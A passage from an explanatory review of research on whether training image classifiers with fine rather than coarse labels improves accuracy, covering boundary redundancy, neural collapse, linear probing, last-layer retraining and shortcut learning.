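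One experiment used networks with 30 hidden neurons and three groupings of CIFAR-10 classes. Fine labels always did better than coarse labels when redundancy was low, did better only on small training sets when it was intermediate, and never did better when it was high.

The concept is hard to measure in real images, and Pirovano and colleagues could not find a definition that works for all data. They instead used the accuracy of a simple linear classifier on the coarse task, because superclasses that a straight boundary can separate probably do not need finer labels. Across many groupings of the clothing images, fine labels tended to help less when the linear classifier was more accurate (a correlation of −0.62). A measure of how tightly each superclass clusters gave a weaker correlation of −0.43.

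To control redundancy exactly, they made artificial data out of points on eight concentric circles that alternate between superclass A and superclass B. Each superclass has four subclasses. If every circle is its own subclass, separating the subclasses takes the same boundaries as separating A from B, and redundancy is zero. If 30% of the points on each circle belong to a different subclass of the same superclass, redundancy is 0.3. It reaches its maximum of 0.75 when all four subclasses are equally common on every circle of their superclass. Changing the redundancy doesn't change the coarse task.

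With zero redundancy, fine labels never did worse than coarse ones and did better when the dataset was small. At higher redundancy, fine labels helped only on even smaller datasets. However, the data contained almost no noise, and training and test accuracy were nearly equal. When the coarse-label network did badly, it had failed to learn the circles at all. The experiment is good evidence that fine labels can make a difficult boundary easier to learn, but it included no samples comparable to a close-up of fur.

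The mixed groupings do not test the ears-and-fur mechanism either. Cats and trucks have no common feature that dogs and cars lack, so a coarse-label network has no such feature to rely on, and its loss stays high until it has learned something about each subclass. The mechanism needs superclasses with a strong common feature, where redundancy is high. For those superclasses, the theory predicts that fine labels help little on the average image and a lot on the rare hard one. The poor results for fine labels on animals and vehicles therefore do not refute the theory, but they show that fine labels can reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

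Pirovano and colleagues then tested convolutional networks on 400 to 24,000 training images from CIFAR-10. Fine labels again did better on the mixed grouping than on animals and vehicles. A network with one convolutional layer followed the earlier pattern, gaining more from fine labels as the number of parameters per image rose. But in AlexNet, a much larger network from 2012, the trend reversed, and fine labels lost their advantage as the training set shrank. Pirovano and colleagues have no explanation for this yet. Networks in practical use are usually closer in size to AlexNet than to a single layer of ten neurons, so the rule that fine labels suit small datasets may not apply to them.

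### Why do natural groupings gain elsewhere?

Fine labels helped on iNaturalist even though its superclasses are a natural grouping, like animals and vehicles. Network size is probably part of the reason. Chen and colleagues also trained a network with 11 million parameters to separate the animals in CIFAR-10 from the vehicles, and fine labels raised its accuracy from 98.42% to 99.20%. The network fitted the training set almost perfectly with either set of labels, so learning the extra boundaries did not make the fit worse. A network with 30 hidden neurons does not have that spare capacity.

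Comparisons between groupings also depend on how the gain is measured. In Chen and colleagues' ten groupings of CIFAR-10, the natural grouping of animals against vehicles had the smallest gain (0.78 points), and one of the mixed groupings had the largest (2.78 points). But the natural grouping had few errors to remove, and its gain was the larger of the two as a share of errors.

| Task | Training classes, coarse and fine | Error, coarse labels | Error, fine labels | Share of errors removed |
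|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals or vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 2 and 10 | 1.58% | 0.80% | 49% |
| Mixed grouping (CIFAR-10) | 2 and 10 | 6.56% | 3.78% | 42% |
| Fruit or vegetables | 2 and 17 | 10.35% | 6.85% | 34% |
| Cats or dogs | 2 and 10 | 7.32% | 5.1–5.3% | 27–30% |
| Living thing or not | 2 and 21,843 | 7.90% | 6.56% | 17% |
| Groups of animals (CIFAR-100) | 10 and 50 | 18.58% | 16.56% | 11% |
| iNaturalist, ResNet-34 | 11 and 1,103 | 5.25% | 4.79% | 9% |
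| iNaturalist, ResNet-50 | 11 and 1,103 | 4.43% | 4.20% | 5% |
| All of CIFAR-100 | 20 and 100 | 14.96% | 14.95% | 0% |

In this table, the share of errors removed falls as the number of coarse classes rises. Chen and colleagues expected a similar pattern because a network that has to distinguish 20 superclasses must learn many features anyway, so finer labels add less. In their tests on CIFAR-100, finer labels produced gains of 2.69 points with 5 superclasses, 2.02 with 10, 0.16 with 15 and 0.01 with 20.

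Unfortunately, this test changed the kinds of superclasses as well as their number. The five superclasses were all groups of mammals that look alike, such as large carnivores and small mammals. The ten were all animals. The larger sets added flowers, trees and vehicles, and the full set also includes furniture. As the number of superclasses grew, so did the share that a network can easily tell apart, and boundary redundancy presumably rose with it. Chen and colleagues measured something very similar by dividing the average number of confusions between subclasses of different superclasses by the average number between subclasses of the same superclass. The higher this ratio, the more fine labels tended to help.

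Redundancy may be lower on iNaturalist than it appears. After two stages of training on 500,000 photographs, the coarse-label network still got one in twenty wrong, which suggests that no simple visible cue separates all 11 groups. iNaturalist also has about 100 subclasses per superclass at the best level, compared with four in Pirovano and colleagues' experiments. In the theory, the common feature's head start is proportional to this number, so a coarse-label network should learn subclass features much less well on iNaturalist. Finally, fine-tuning on the coarse labels can remove distinctions that do not help, whereas Pirovano and colleagues scored their fine-label networks without this step.

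Any of these differences could explain the result, and no experiment has varied them one at a time. Network size alone cannot explain it, because ResNet-50 gained less from fine labels than the smaller ResNet-34.

### Unfamiliar cameras, object outlines and human judgement

Some researchers have varied label granularity and measured something other than average accuracy on familiar data. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing difficult images, in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. They pretrained several kinds of network on ImageNet with 5, 17, 37, 85, 232 or 1,000 classes, then fine-tuned them to recognise 182 animal species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. They tested each network on photographs from the cameras used in fine-tuning and from cameras in new places, and compared its score on the new cameras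 with the score predicted from its result on the familiar ones.

Networks pretrained on all 1,000 classes were the most robust by this measure, but those with 232 classes came close. Robustness changed little from there down to 37 classes, then dropped noticeably at 17. Even five classes gave much better results than no pretraining. The levels with 85 classes or fewer are again coarser than the 182-species target. Only the step from 232 to 1,000 classes resembles fine-label training, and it made little difference. New cameras also change the background, the light and the angle, so the accuracy drop on them doesn't measure how often the common feature is missing.

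Coarser labels can be better for locating objects. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) covers networks that learn to draw a box around an object from training labels that only name it. Coarser labels improved a standard score for the boxes by 4.3 points on aircraft and 4.4 on birds, but made no difference on ImageNet. A likely reason for the gains is that a network trained to tell similar species apart focuses on a small detail, such as a patch on the wing, and draws its box around that instead of the whole bird. If so, fine labels do direct a network towards subclass features, as the theory predicts, but this does not always help.

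*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) reports another benefit of coarse labels. Networks trained on as few as eight broad classes agreed with human judgements of which objects are similar better than networks trained on the usual 1,000 classes. Mehta and Bonner divided the ImageNet photographs into 2 to 64 classes, using the main directions of variation in another network's representation, and trained hundreds of networks on them. The human judgements came from about 4.7 million trials in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures. The networks trained on as few as eight classes also matched or exceeded the 1,000-class networks in their similarity to activity in the visual areas of human and monkey brains.

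This is a good reason not to assume that coarse labels produce a worse representation in every respect. But it is little evidence about fur close-ups, because the human judgements were about how similar different kinds of object are, not how breeds differ, and Mehta and Bonner did not measure accuracy on images that lack a common feature.

### Large pretrained models and language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers that started with random weights. No published study seems to have trained language models on nested labels at several levels of detail and compared their accuracy on the coarsest labels. The closest experiments each differ in some important way.

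Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hate*, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, two small models (about seven billion parameters each) that accept both images and text, to recognise hateful memes. The coarse label was "hateful" or "neutral". For 2,030 memes, they added two finer labels, one for whether the tone was uncivil and one for whether the content was intolerant. Fine labels alone gave about the same accuracy on the hateful-or-neutral task as the coarse label alone. LLaVA scored 73% with either, and Qwen scored 75% with the fine labels and 77% with the coarse one. Training on both kinds of label raised accuracy to 76% for LLaVA and 82% for Qwen.

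But "uncivil" is not a subclass of "hateful" the way "poodle" is of "dog", because an uncivil meme can be hateful or harmless. A meme can also be both uncivil and intolerant. The result supports giving a model more information about each example, but it does not show whether dividing a category into subclasses helps.

*Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection* (2021) reports a comparable result for text, using small networks that predate today's language models. Training them to predict subtypes of toxicity as a second task improved the score for separating toxic comments from harmless ones by 0.26%.

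*SL-Ground* (2026) tests pretrained object detectors that take class names as text. After fine-tuning on coarse labels, the body types of cars, the detectors did well on types but scored close to zero on the finer labels, brands and models. Two detectors trained on car models could recognise some types and brands, but they scored only 10.3 and 14.5 out of 100 on the car models themselves. These two detectors had learned the fine labels too poorly to show what good fine-label training would do.

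The theory also assumes that training starts from random weights, which respond about equally weakly to ears and fur. A large model pretrained on millions of captioned pictures has probably seen many Persian cats with "Persian" in the caption, so it may already recognise the coat. Fine-tuning on "cat" and "dog" would then not need to teach it the subclass feature, but could still lead it to rely on the ears and give the coat little weight.

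## Are the subclass features missing from the network, or present but unused?

A network trained on coarse labels often keeps some information about subclasses. This information can be nearly complete when the subclasses look very different and patchy when they look alike. One common training method makes a network lose much of what it had learned. These findings come from ordinary images, in which the common feature is visible. No published study seems to have checked whether a coarse-label network's representation of a fur close-up contains enough information to identify a cat.

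The answer determines how much of the network a developer has to retrain. ResNet-18, an 18-layer network used in much of this research, has about 11 million parameters, but with two classes its last layer has only about 1,000. If the backbone still responds to a Persian's coat, a new last layer could give that response more weight. Retraining only the last layer takes little compute. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) retrained one on 1.2 million images in minutes on a single graphics processor, after computing the representations once. If the backbone does not respond to the coat, a new last layer won't help, and the developer has to retrain the whole network.

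The usual test is a linear probe. The researcher freezes the network, trains a linear classifier on its representations to predict the subclass, and tests it on new images. If the classifier predicts the subclass well, the representations contain subclass information that a last layer could use. If it doesn't, the information may be absent, or present in a form that a linear classifier cannot extract.

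### Neural collapse

Neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020, gives good reason to expect the probe to fail. It appears when training continues after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training set. The representations of all training images with the same label move towards their class average, and the class averages settle at equal distances from one another. The last layer's weights line up with these averages, and the network in effect picks the class whose average is nearest.

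*Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) writes the first of these properties as z_i = μ_{y_i}, which means that the representation of image *i* equals the average representation for its class. If this held exactly in a cat-or-dog network, every training photograph of a cat would have the same representation, so the representation would not distinguish a Persian from a Siamese.

In practice, researchers measure how close a network has come to this state. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, use the standard measure

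NC₁ = (1/C) · Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where C is the number of classes, Σ_W describes the spread of images around their class average, and Σ_B describes the spread of the class averages. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which works like division for matrices, and Tr adds up the results. A value near zero means that the spread within classes is tiny compared with the gaps between them.

A tiny spread within a class can still contain a clear pattern. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. The first is −5 for cats and 5 for dogs. The second is 0.05 for Persians and −0.05 for Siamese, and individual animals vary by about 0.01. On a plot of all the animals, the cats would look like a single dot. But a linear probe could separate the two breeds almost perfectly by ignoring the first number and magnifying the second.

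NC₁ also does not measure variation in directions where the class averages are the same, because the pseudo-inverse is zero in those directions. In the example, cats and dogs differ on average only in the first number, so the gap between Persians and Siamese would add nothing to NC₁ however large it was. With five classes, the averages can differ in at most four directions, while ResNet-18's representation has 512.

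Many networks may not reach neural collapse. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, measured NC₁ on four common benchmarks and found that collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training.

### Ten classes from five labels

Yang and colleagues looked for a pattern that remained in a network after neural collapse. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the five pair labels until NC₁ was close to zero.

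To see what was left of the original classes, they computed the average squared distance between the representations of every two classes. Early in training, images of the same original class drew together, and the two classes in each pair merged only later. Even after 1,000 passes through the data, airplanes were still closer to other airplanes than to dogs.

Yang and colleagues then tried to recover the ten classes without using the original labels. They reduced the representations to two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps similar images close together, and split each pair into two clusters with k-means. Using the clusters as labels, they trained a linear probe on the full representations and scored it on the normal CIFAR-10 test set. The clusters had no names, so Yang and colleagues tried each way of matching them to the original classes and reported the best score.

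The probe's accuracy was above 93%, about the same as that of a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. A classifier that always recognised the pair but guessed between its two members would have scored 50%. The probe was scored on new images, so the pattern is not limited to the training images.

### Subclasses that look alike

The odd pairs made this an easy case. An airplane and a dog share almost nothing that distinguishes them from a frog and a car, so the network had to learn what each looks like to fit the pair labels. Boundary redundancy, as Pirovano and colleagues call it, was low here but is probably high for cats and dogs.

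Yang and colleagues tested a more natural grouping, the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, which contain five similar classes each. After training on the superclass labels, the ResNet-18 separated some subclasses but not others. Among the vehicles, it separated buses, pickup trucks and trains from bicycles and motorcycles, but it mixed bicycles with motorcycles. It also mixed crabs with lobsters. When Yang and colleagues merged the same 100 classes into 20 random groups, the network separated the subclasses much better.

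They found the same tendency in artificial data, where they could control how similar two subclasses were. They divided the average squared distance between subclasses of one superclass by the average within a subclass. A ratio of about 1 means that the subclasses are not separated. The ratio rose clearly above 1 only when the subclasses differed enough.

These results are discouraging for dog breeds, which look more alike than buses and bicycles. However, the CIFAR-100 evidence consists of two-dimensional t-SNE plots, which can mix groups that a linear probe on all 512 numbers would separate. The bicycles and motorcycles may therefore be easier to tell apart than they look in the plots.

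The type of network also matters. DenseNet gave results similar to ResNet's. In VGG, an older design, images from the two classes in each CIFAR-10 pair were, early in training, already about as close to each other as images of a single class. Yang and colleagues call VGG a partial counterexample and have no explanation for it. ResNet and DenseNet both have connections that skip over layers, which VGG lacks, but nobody seems to have tested whether this is the cause. The VGG result is also based on average distances, which could hide a small gap like the one in the two-number example.

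### Learned, then unlearned

The best evidence that networks can lose subclass features comes from a different training method, supervised contrastive learning. It trains the backbone directly, by pulling together the representations of images with the same label and pushing apart those with different labels. Its best-known weakness is class collapse, in which the subclasses of a class become impossible to tell apart.

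Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 superclass labels of CIFAR-100. During training, they repeatedly used a linear probe to test how well its representations distinguished the 100 subclasses. The probe's accuracy rose for about 200 passes through the data, reaching around 80% on some subclasses, such as roads, rockets and the sea, and then fell to a low value. This decline didn't show in superclass accuracy, which never fell.

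Training on superclass labels alone removed much of the subclass information, but not all of it. In a comparison of training methods, the probe scored 26.11% on the subclasses after this training, and 41.37% when the training also included a contrastive loss that ignores labels. With no subclass information left, the best possible score would have been 20%, achieved by always recognising the superclass and guessing among its five subclasses. On an altered version of CIFAR-100, the network trained on superclass labels alone scored 61.10% on superclasses and 28.13% on subclasses. Guessing within the correctly recognised superclasses would have given about 12% on subclasses.

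Breed probes are only an indirect test of whether the network can handle hard samples, because class collapse can occur even when the network uses fur. A network could detect every breed's coat and give all of them the same representation, "cat". A probe could not tell the breeds apart, but the network would classify a fur close-up correctly. Conversely, a probe might identify Persians by their flat faces in a network that has learned nothing about coats.

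### Why simple solutions lose the subclass

Xue and colleagues explain the unlearning with a simple model of the data. Each image is a list of numbers,

x = y·φ₁·v₁ + (y_sub·φ₂ + μ₂)·v₂ + background + noise.

In their example, y is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, while y_sub is 1 for fluffy animals and −1 for the rest. The perpendicular vectors v₁ and v₂ are the features for species and fluffiness. The constants φ₁ and φ₂ set their strengths, and μ₂ is the average level of the fluffiness feature. The network is linear, with the representation Wx + b, so the length of Wv₂ measures how strongly the network responds to fluffiness.

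Every set of weights that minimises the training loss gives all training images of dogs one representation and all training images of cats another. The theorems show that such weights can still behave very differently on new images:

- **Theorem 4.3.** With high probability, some weights minimise the loss and still respond to fluffiness, so that ‖Wv₂‖ stays above a fixed positive number. A linear classifier can then tell fluffy from non-fluffy animals almost perfectly in new images.
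- **Theorem 4.4.** Among all the weights that minimise the loss, consider those with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squares. If μ₂ = 0, then with high probability ‖Wv₂‖ = 0 for these weights, and no linear classifier can predict fluffiness better than chance.

Both can be true because the training images leave many of the weights undetermined. Each image contains far more numbers than there are training images, so the training images do not vary in some directions, and changing the weights in those directions does not affect the loss. The noise makes some of these directions overlap slightly with fluffiness. With n photographs, m altered copies of each and noise of strength σ, the overlap is of order σ/√(mn).

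The network needs very large weights to respond to fluffiness through such a small overlap. In the training images, the response to the noise exactly cancels the response to fluffiness. A new image has different noise, so the response to fluffiness remains. The solution with the smallest norm doesn't have these large weights, so it doesn't respond to fluffiness.

Gradient descent often favours simple solutions, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Xue and colleagues conjecture that this bias causes the unlearning, but researchers still disagree about which solutions gradient descent favours for this type of loss. Xue and colleagues do prove, in Theorem 4.5, that the network learns fluffiness early in training if μ₂ is far enough from zero. In a simulation, fluffy and non-fluffy animals of each species formed four separate groups by step 45 and later merged into two.

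In *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) object that these theorems concern a version of the contrastive loss that is rarely used in practice. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the ResNet-18 experiment, which used the standard version.

The model has a more serious problem when applied to coarse labels. In the model, fluffiness is equally common in cats and dogs, so it doesn't help identify the animal in the picture. But a Persian's coat is evidence for "cat", and a network can gain by keeping track of it. The theorems show how a network loses a feature that is useless for its task, which is less surprising than losing a useful one.

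### Do these results contradict the coarse-label theorem?

Hong and colleagues prove that a coarse-label network responds only very weakly to subclass features. A theorem by Yang and colleagues seems to conflict with this. Their data come in four clusters, two labelled +1 and two labelled −1. After training on these labels, images from the same cluster have much more similar representations than images from different clusters with the same label, so the network still distinguishes the subclasses.

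The four clusters share no features. Their centres are at right angles to one another, so the two clusters labelled +1 are no more alike than two clusters with opposite labels. The network can therefore fit the labels only by learning each cluster separately. It is as if cat breeds had no common feature, such as ear shape, to set them apart from dogs, and each breed could be recognised only by its coat.

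The two proofs also assume different training. In Hong and colleagues' proof, an image loses influence once the network classifies it confidently, which keeps the response to the coat small. Yang and colleagues use a loss, −y·f(x)/2, whose slope is constant, so every image keeps its full influence. Their proof covers only an early stage of training, while the neurons' responses are still small. Xue and colleagues also found subclass features early in training, so the theorem doesn't establish whether those features last.

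The experimental results are also compatible with the coarse-label theorem, because a probe can use even a weak response. In the earlier example with 30 breeds, the fur close-up scored 0.31 for "cat" and 0.92 for "dog". If a new last layer multiplied the coat response by 30, the close-up would score about 9.2 for "cat" and still 0.92 for "dog".

Hong and colleagues do not consider this possibility, because they fix the last layer's weights at 1. But they prove that the neurons that detect each coat stay active throughout training, so a new last layer would have something to amplify. This suggests that even in their model, the subclass features are present but too weak to affect the answer. Whether the repair would work in a real network depends on the noise, because multiplying a faint signal by 30 also multiplies any noise in the same neurons.

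### Probing studies since 2025

Newer studies support the view that variation within a class can survive training, but none repeats the most relevant experiment, which is to probe for breeds in a network trained only on a natural superclass such as "dog".

*BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model trained to match pictures of living things with their taxonomic names. After extensive training, its representations still varied within a species, in directions at right angles to the differences between species. NC₁ does not measure variation in these directions. However, the model had far more classes than the 768 numbers in its representation, while theories of neural collapse usually assume fewer classes than numbers. A cat-or-dog network has two classes and hundreds of numbers, so it has much more room to collapse.

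*Hypernym Bias* (2025) reports that linear probes of ImageNet classifiers recognised broad categories better when trained on the usual 1,000 narrow labels than when trained on the broad labels. This suggests that fine labels can help even if a developer uses them only to retrain the last layer. But these backbones were already trained on ImageNet's narrow classes, so the result doesn't show what a backbone trained on coarse labels would retain.

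*Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) maps, for each class, how the units in a layer are connected through their activity. Late in training, these maps became more variable within each class, even as the representations collapsed. The usual measure therefore misses some within-class variation, though the finding does not show that this variation corresponds to subclasses.

### Retraining the last layer

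Kirichenko and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a network can contain a useful feature without using it. They studied spurious features, which correlate with the label in the training data but aren't part of what the label means. The task in Waterbirds, one of their benchmarks, is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. A network trained on these images relies on the background and does badly on waterbirds photographed on land.

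Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, keeps the backbone and trains a new last layer on a small set of images in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. They also used it to predict hair colour in CelebA, where blond men are rare, and on two text benchmarks, MultiNLI (whether one sentence contradicts another) and CivilComments (whether a comment is toxic).

| Benchmark | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
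|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Accuracy in the worst group rose substantially without new backbone features. Average accuracy fell on all four benchmarks because the spurious feature predicts the correct label for most examples.

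In the training set of one version of Waterbirds, the background predicted the label perfectly. The network's accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%, but it rose to 94% when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so the network could recognise the birds. It may not have learned this from the two coarse labels, however, because it had been pretrained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include dozens of kinds of bird.

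Another experiment avoided this problem by training small networks from scratch. The top half of each picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, which was easy to classify. The bottom half was harder and showed a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the top half and scored 0% on the worst group of pictures where the halves conflicted. A new linear classifier trained on the frozen representation could still identify the bottom half with high accuracy for the digits and clothes, but not for the cars and trucks. When the halves agreed in only 99% of the training pictures, the classifier succeeded for all three.

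The top half of each picture was always reliable, like the ears in Hong and colleagues' training set. A network can therefore retain a second feature it never needed, unless that feature is much harder to learn. Fur is at a further disadvantage because a Persian's coat appears only in the photographs of Persians, whereas the bottom half showed a car or truck in every picture.

Even when the information is present, a new last layer may recover only part of it. ImageNet networks tend to judge by texture rather than shape when the two conflict. One such network followed shape in 21.4% of these cases. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised the figure to 34.0%, but training a whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) also tested last-layer retraining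 on medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to spurious features. By contrast, *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) argues that ordinary training already produces sufficient representations for all groups.

Hill and colleagues found that the gains from retraining came mainly from a better balance between groups in the retraining data. When the balance was the same as in the training set, retraining did not improve on the original network. Some researchers had reported gains even with the same imbalance. Hill and colleagues first suspected that neural collapse explained those gains, but their experiments did not support this.

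For a cat-or-dog network, this means another batch of ordinary photographs would probably not help. The ears distinguish cats from dogs in nearly all of them, so training the new last layer on them would do little to increase the weight given to the coat. Retraining would need fur close-ups labelled "cat" or "dog", or ordinary photographs labelled by breed.

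## Is this the same thing as shortcut learning or reliance on spurious features?

By a common definition, a network that tells cats from dogs by ear shape alone has learned a shortcut. But ear shape is a real difference between the animals, not a spurious feature like a lawn that appears behind most of the dogs in the training images. Networks seem to rely on both kinds of feature for much the same reasons. However, the two kinds cause failures on different test images, and finer labels probably help more when the feature is real.

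### What counts as a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. A rule that only memorises the training images fails on all new ones, while the intended rule works on new images of any kind. A shortcut works on new images from the same source as the training set, but not on images that differ from them systematically.

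In their demonstration, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify them by position. It did well on new images with the same layout, but no better than random guessing when the shapes swapped places. Nothing in the training set indicated that shape was the intended rule.

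Going by ears alone fits this definition if close-ups of fur appear only at test time, as they do in the theorem. Hong and colleagues write that coarse labels allow the learner "to take shortcuts". But if 2% of the ordinary test photographs are close-ups, the rule makes some mistakes even on the standard test, so it is harder to say whether the rule is a shortcut or just imperfect.

Other definitions give a different answer. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find no agreed formal definition and describe three approaches. The first is that of Geirhos and colleagues. The second counts a feature as a shortcut only if its link to the label is not causal, which would exclude ear shape. The third counts a feature as a shortcut if tiny, deliberate changes to the image can disrupt it.

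Li and colleagues then propose their own definition, in which a core feature has the same value for two inputs exactly when the inputs have the same label. Colour, for example, is a shortcut relative to a core feature if the model is especially prone to give different answers to two images of the same class that differ only in colour. This definition does not suit the cat-and-dog problem well, because it requires a feature to take exactly as many values as there are classes, so ear shape could be "cat" or "dog" but never "out of view". It is also very broad. Li and colleagues prove that if a core feature exists and the model is less than perfectly accurate, then some feature is a shortcut relative to it, so almost every classifier in use would count as having a shortcut.

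### Incomplete features and spurious features

Geirhos and colleagues give examples of both kinds of feature. One network recognises cows by the grass around them, which is not part of the cow, and so fails on a cow at the beach. Another classifies a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Skin texture is a real attribute of an elephant, but the network mistakenly treats it as the whole definition.

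The network in the elephant example relies on texture and neglects shape. Networks that do this have usually trained on ImageNet's 1,000 narrow classes, which include many dog breeds, and these fine labels may be one of the reasons they learned texture so well. The example therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the story about ears and fur.

Ear shape is a valid but incomplete feature. When the ears are out of view, the network has little evidence about the class, and its accuracy should fall towards 50%. A spurious feature can also be strongly present and indicate the wrong class, as when a waterbird stands on land, and accuracy can then fall far below 50%.

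Relying on a spurious feature can push test accuracy below chance, as experiments on Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, show. The task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. In *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020), the colour agreed with the label in 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A network with standard training scored 23.7% on the test, about half the accuracy of guessing. An identical network trained on grey digits scored 73.0%, close to the maximum of 75% that the deliberately noisy labels allowed.

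| What the network relies on | Test that exposes it | Should finer labels help? |
|---|---|---|
| Ear shape (valid but incomplete) | Photographs in which the ears are missing | Yes, if the breeds differ in something still visible |
| Background (spurious) | Photographs in which the background is missing or typical of the other class | Partly: they encourage learning about the animal, but the background remains useful |

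If birds are labeled by species instead of as waterbirds or landbirds, water in the background doesn't distinguish one waterbird from another, so the network has to learn what each bird looks like. But the water still rules out all the landbirds, so using it still improves the network's predictions. Species labels could even add new spurious features, if one species usually appears over open sea and another among reeds. This may partly explain why, in the wildlife-camera experiment by Ramanujan and colleagues, going from 232 to 1,000 pretraining classes improved accuracy on unfamiliar cameras so little.

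It is not always easy to tell spurious features from genuine ones by testing, because either kind can be missing or misleading. A classifier that detects collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them relies on a spurious feature and fails when the drain is absent. Ear shape is a genuine feature for telling cats from dogs, but it can mislead because the Scottish Fold, a cat, has ears that fold down like those of many dogs.

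In Hong and colleagues' data model, features such as coat and ears define the label, so a picture with a Persian's coat and a full set of dog ears would belong to both superclasses. Misleading ears can therefore appear only as a faint trace. A background doesn't define the label, so nothing prevents it from indicating the wrong superclass.

### Digits above cars and trucks

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested whether a network learns a second reliable feature when a simpler one is available. Each of their MNIST-CIFAR images has a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs the digit 0 with a car and the other pairs the digit 1 with a truck, so either half of the image is enough to identify the class. Kirichenko and colleagues later used the same kind of image in experiments on retraining the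 last layer.

Shah and colleagues trained four standard networks on 50,000 of these images. They then replaced either the digit or the photograph in each test image with one from a randomly chosen image. Replacing the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while replacing the photographs left their answers unchanged and the scores behind those answers essentially the same. The photographs were not too difficult to learn from, since GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the cars and trucks alone.

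There is no general, rigorous definition of a feature, so researchers build artificial data, such as these images, in which the features are obvious (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023, *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*).

Shah and colleagues measure simplicity precisely, by counting the straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes. In their numerical data, one coordinate might separate the classes with a single cut, while another has the classes in alternating bands and needs several cuts. Their networks used only the simplest coordinate, even when 249 more complex ones each predicted the label perfectly.

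This differs from the mechanism in the coarse-label theorem. Every MNIST-CIFAR image contains a car or a truck, so the network fails to learn the photograph well because it is more complex than the digit, not because it is rarer. In Hong and colleagues' model, a single neuron can detect either a coat or a pair of ears, so the two are equally simple, and the coat is learned poorly because it is rarer. In real photographs, a feature could be both more complex and rarer.

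Shah and colleagues also tested what happens when some training examples are hard, which the theorem leaves open. They made the simple coordinate uninformative for 10% of the examples, so a rule based on it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy. The complex coordinates were still enough to classify every example. Six networks of different sizes scored between 94% and 95% on test data and continued not to use the complex coordinates. But they scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on their training data, so they must have memorised many of the examples that the simple coordinate could not classify.

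This supports Hong and colleagues' suggestion that a network may overfit its few hard training samples before it learns the features that identify them. The support is limited because the neglected coordinates were complex rather than rare.

### Blocking the digits

More training does not seem to reduce the bias. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports that on a ten-class version of these images, accuracy on altered test images did not improve late in training.

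In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) returned to the two-class version to look for the cause of the failure. Yunis used singular value decomposition, which splits each layer's weights into directions ranked by strength. In a small four-layer network, the top two directions in the first layer were detectors for the digits 0 and 1. Yunis then trained a new network from scratch while blocking the top three directions of every layer of the old one, and repeated this for many rounds.

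In the first rounds, swapping a 0 for a 1 reversed nearly every answer, while swapping the car for a truck had almost no effect. In later rounds, swapping the vehicle caused errors on more than 70% of images. Total error on ordinary test images also rose, because the networks had less and less of the digit to use and the vehicles were harder to classify.

So the network could learn the photographs once the digits no longer interfered. The same method should work in Hong and colleagues' model. If the ear detectors were blocked, the cat photographs would keep influencing training until the network had learned the coats. But the method failed when Yunis applied it to larger image classifiers.

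Yunis also checked whether the early networks had information about the vehicles without using it. A linear probe distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy in early networks and 69.3% in late ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the early networks already had a little information. The improvement is about as large as the uncertainty in the later figure, so it is weak evidence that the late networks had more.

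### Gradient starvation

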